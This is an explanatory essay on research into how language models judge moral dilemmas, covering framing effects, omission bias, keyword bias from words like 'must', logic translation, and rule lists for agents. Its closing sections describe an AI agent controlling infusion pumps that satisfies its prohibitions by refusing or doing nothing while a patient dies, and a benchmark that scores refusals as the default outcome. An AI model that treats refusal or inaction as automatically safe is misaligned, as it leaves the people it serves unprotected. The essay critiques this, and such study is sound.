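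In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on variations of 302 dilemmas in which somebody can break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation states the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life". Others describe the victims' suffering vividly or turn strangers into family. Most variations made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act, and the phrase about prevented harm had the largest average effect.

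That phrase adds emphasis but doesn't change the outcomes, so a model that had already counted the hostages' lives would have no reason to change its answer. People are also susceptible. In a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas, the same variation moved their answers by 8 points, and making the victims family members moved them by 12.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) study acts and omissions in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. The driver can secure either outcome in both versions, so a model whose advice depends only on the outcome should advise speaking up in one and staying silent in the other. If a model advises doing nothing in both, Lee and colleagues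 count this as omission bias.

The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and within each of three model families the larger model had the lower rate. But Gemini also advised intervening in both versions of 23% of the pairs, which is just as inconsistent about the deer. The rates are also not typical of moral dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues selected stories on which simulated philosophers disagreed. These stories produced about 30% omission bias on average, compared with 12% for the stories they left out.

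Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering, or to reason step by step, reduced omission bias. Asking it to answer first and then argue against its answer increased the bias. The prompts that reduced the bias also made models advise action more often in both versions, so part of the improvement replaced one inconsistency with another.

Reasoning seems to bring some judgements closer to people's. For one healthcare vignette in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people rated responsibility for a disease at 3.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.91 for reasoning models and 3.66 for other models. But matching an average is a weak test, because a model could do it without responding to whether the disease was avoidable.

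### The effect of "must"

A model may also infer a duty from a single word. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into 445 everyday sentences that express no obligation, such as "I play with the boy's cars". They then asked six models whether each sentence expressed an obligation.

| Model | Judged deontic without the keyword | With the keyword |
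|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 2% | 98% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 4% | 96% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 1% | 86% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0% | 54% |
| **Gemma 9B** | 1% | 89% |
| **Qwen 7B** | 2% | 88% |

The abstract's figure of over 90% applies only to the two GPT-4o models. Negated forms such as "must not" had about the same effect.

People respond to these words too. When a hundred participants rated how strongly everyday sentences implied an obligation, "must" raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the participants' scale started at 1 and GPT-4o's evidently at 0.

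The wording of the question may also explain part of the effect. "I must play with the boy's cars" expresses an obligation, at least grammatically, even if nobody has a real duty to play with toy cars. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, the GPT-4o models answered no for almost all the everyday sentences, with or without the keyword, but several other models still answered yes more often when the keyword was present.

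The keyword "must" had the least effect in stories where avoidability is relevant. Park and colleagues wrote 110 stories in which something gets in the way of a duty. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls her out of town that morning. Adding "must" to such stories did not consistently make models more likely to answer that the duty still held. This is some evidence that models use the circumstances given in a story, although it doesn't show that their answers are correct.

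The proposed remedy is to put four labelled examples in the prompt, two of real obligations and two of sentences that only sound like them, and to ask the model to explain its reasoning. This cut the average share of everyday sentences that models judged obligatory from 88% to 28%, while their recognition of real obligations stayed at 95%. With the examples alone, models still judged 41% of everyday sentences obligatory. The full remedy was less reliable for some models, and GPT-4o-mini still judged 51% of these sentences obligatory.

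Researchers who study models' internal components face the same difficulty. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) notes that a component which changes the answer to a moral question may be responding to moral content, to normative judgement of any kind, or just to a cue word. The paper develops controls to distinguish these possibilities in 14 open-weight models.

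### Errors of translation and errors of inference

One way to limit the influence of wording is to have the model translate a story into logic and have a solver derive the verdict. The solver applies the same rules every time, but a bad translation can still lead to a wrong verdict. A model with keyword bias might translate "a picnic list should include sandwiches" as O*p*, and the solver would then treat including sandwiches as a duty.

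Testers can locate a model's errors by testing inference and translation separately. To test inference, they give the model a correct game table and ask who could have prevented the harm. To test translation, they give it the story, ask for the table, and compare the result with one that experts have agreed on. If the model does well at inference but badly at translation, a solver won't help much, because it only replaces the inference step.

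Nie and colleagues tried an early version of the second task, asking language models to identify the factors in each story, such as whether the harm was inevitable. An early GPT-3.5 model was right 71% of the time on the moral factors, most of which have two possible values. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all five factors of a story right only about 18% of the time. Later models may do far better, but even small errors accumulate quickly in a formal description.

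For each model, they also examined ten moral stories on which its verdict differed from people's. In the models' explanations, a small GPT-3 model misstated the facts of three stories, Claude v1 of two, and GPT-4 of none. GPT-4's disagreements therefore seem to come from how it weighed the facts, a problem better translation would not solve. However, an explanation written afterwards is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer.

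Whether a translation error matters can depend on the target language. "If the car hits her, it ought to call an ambulance" can become *h* → O*c* or O(*h* → *c*), and Chisholm's paradox relies on the difference. In the answer set programs of Gupta and colleagues, both formulas become the same constraint, which excludes any world with a collision and no call. A model that confuses the two formulas therefore still produces the same program, but that program cannot represent the distinction. Gupta and colleagues say the distinction lies in whether we check for the collision in the actual world or in the acceptable ones.

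When a language model judges whether a harm was preventable, the most dangerous mistake is to leave out an option, such as a lifeguard's rope that the story mentions only in passing. A preventable harm may then seem unpreventable, as it can when a game graph is incomplete. Asking the model to list every agent's options before it sees the question about blame would make such omissions easier to spot.

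### Rules that refusal always satisfies

A developer can also avoid difficult judgements by giving a model a list of acts it must never perform. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub> be the forbidden acts, and let the violation V be *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *x*<sub>n</sub>. If the model can always refuse, and refusing is not on the list, then refusal guarantees ¬V whatever anybody else does. This is stronger than the axiom of avoidance, which requires only that some possible world contain no violation. The rules therefore never conflict, and no scenario, however contrived, can force the model to break one.

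The guarantee covers only what the model itself does. Suppose an AI agent controls a hospital's infusion pumps under the rule "never start a lethal dose", and a nurse mistypes a number and starts one. The agent could prevent the patient's death by stopping the pump, but it breaks no rule if it does nothing and the patient dies.

Adding the rule "always stop a lethal dose" covers this case, but the agent can then no longer satisfy every rule by refusing. Two such duties can also conflict if, for example, two pumps malfunction and the agent can stop only one in time.

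*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 90 dilemmas, each with a stated outcome if nobody acts, such as a runaway trolley killing five people. A model that refuses to answer is assigned this default outcome. This is fair for an agent that controls something, but less so for a chatbot discussing a hypothetical trolley. The scoring program also assigns the default outcome to answers it cannot read, so a formatting error can count as a moral choice.

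Without instructions, nine of the ten small and mid-sized models prioritised avoiding direct personal harm over reducing total harm. Singh and colleagues then told the models which principles to put first. Average adherence ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models scored higher when the top rule was to avoid direct harm than when it was to minimise the number of people hurt. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the kind of rule, but they also warn that scores for different sets of rules are not comparable.

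A ranking of this kind offers a compromise for the pumps. If the prohibitions come first and the duty to stop a lethal dose comes second, an agent can satisfy every prohibition by refusing, but it violates the duty if it leaves the pump running. The ranking still requires the agent to let somebody die when only a forbidden act would save them.
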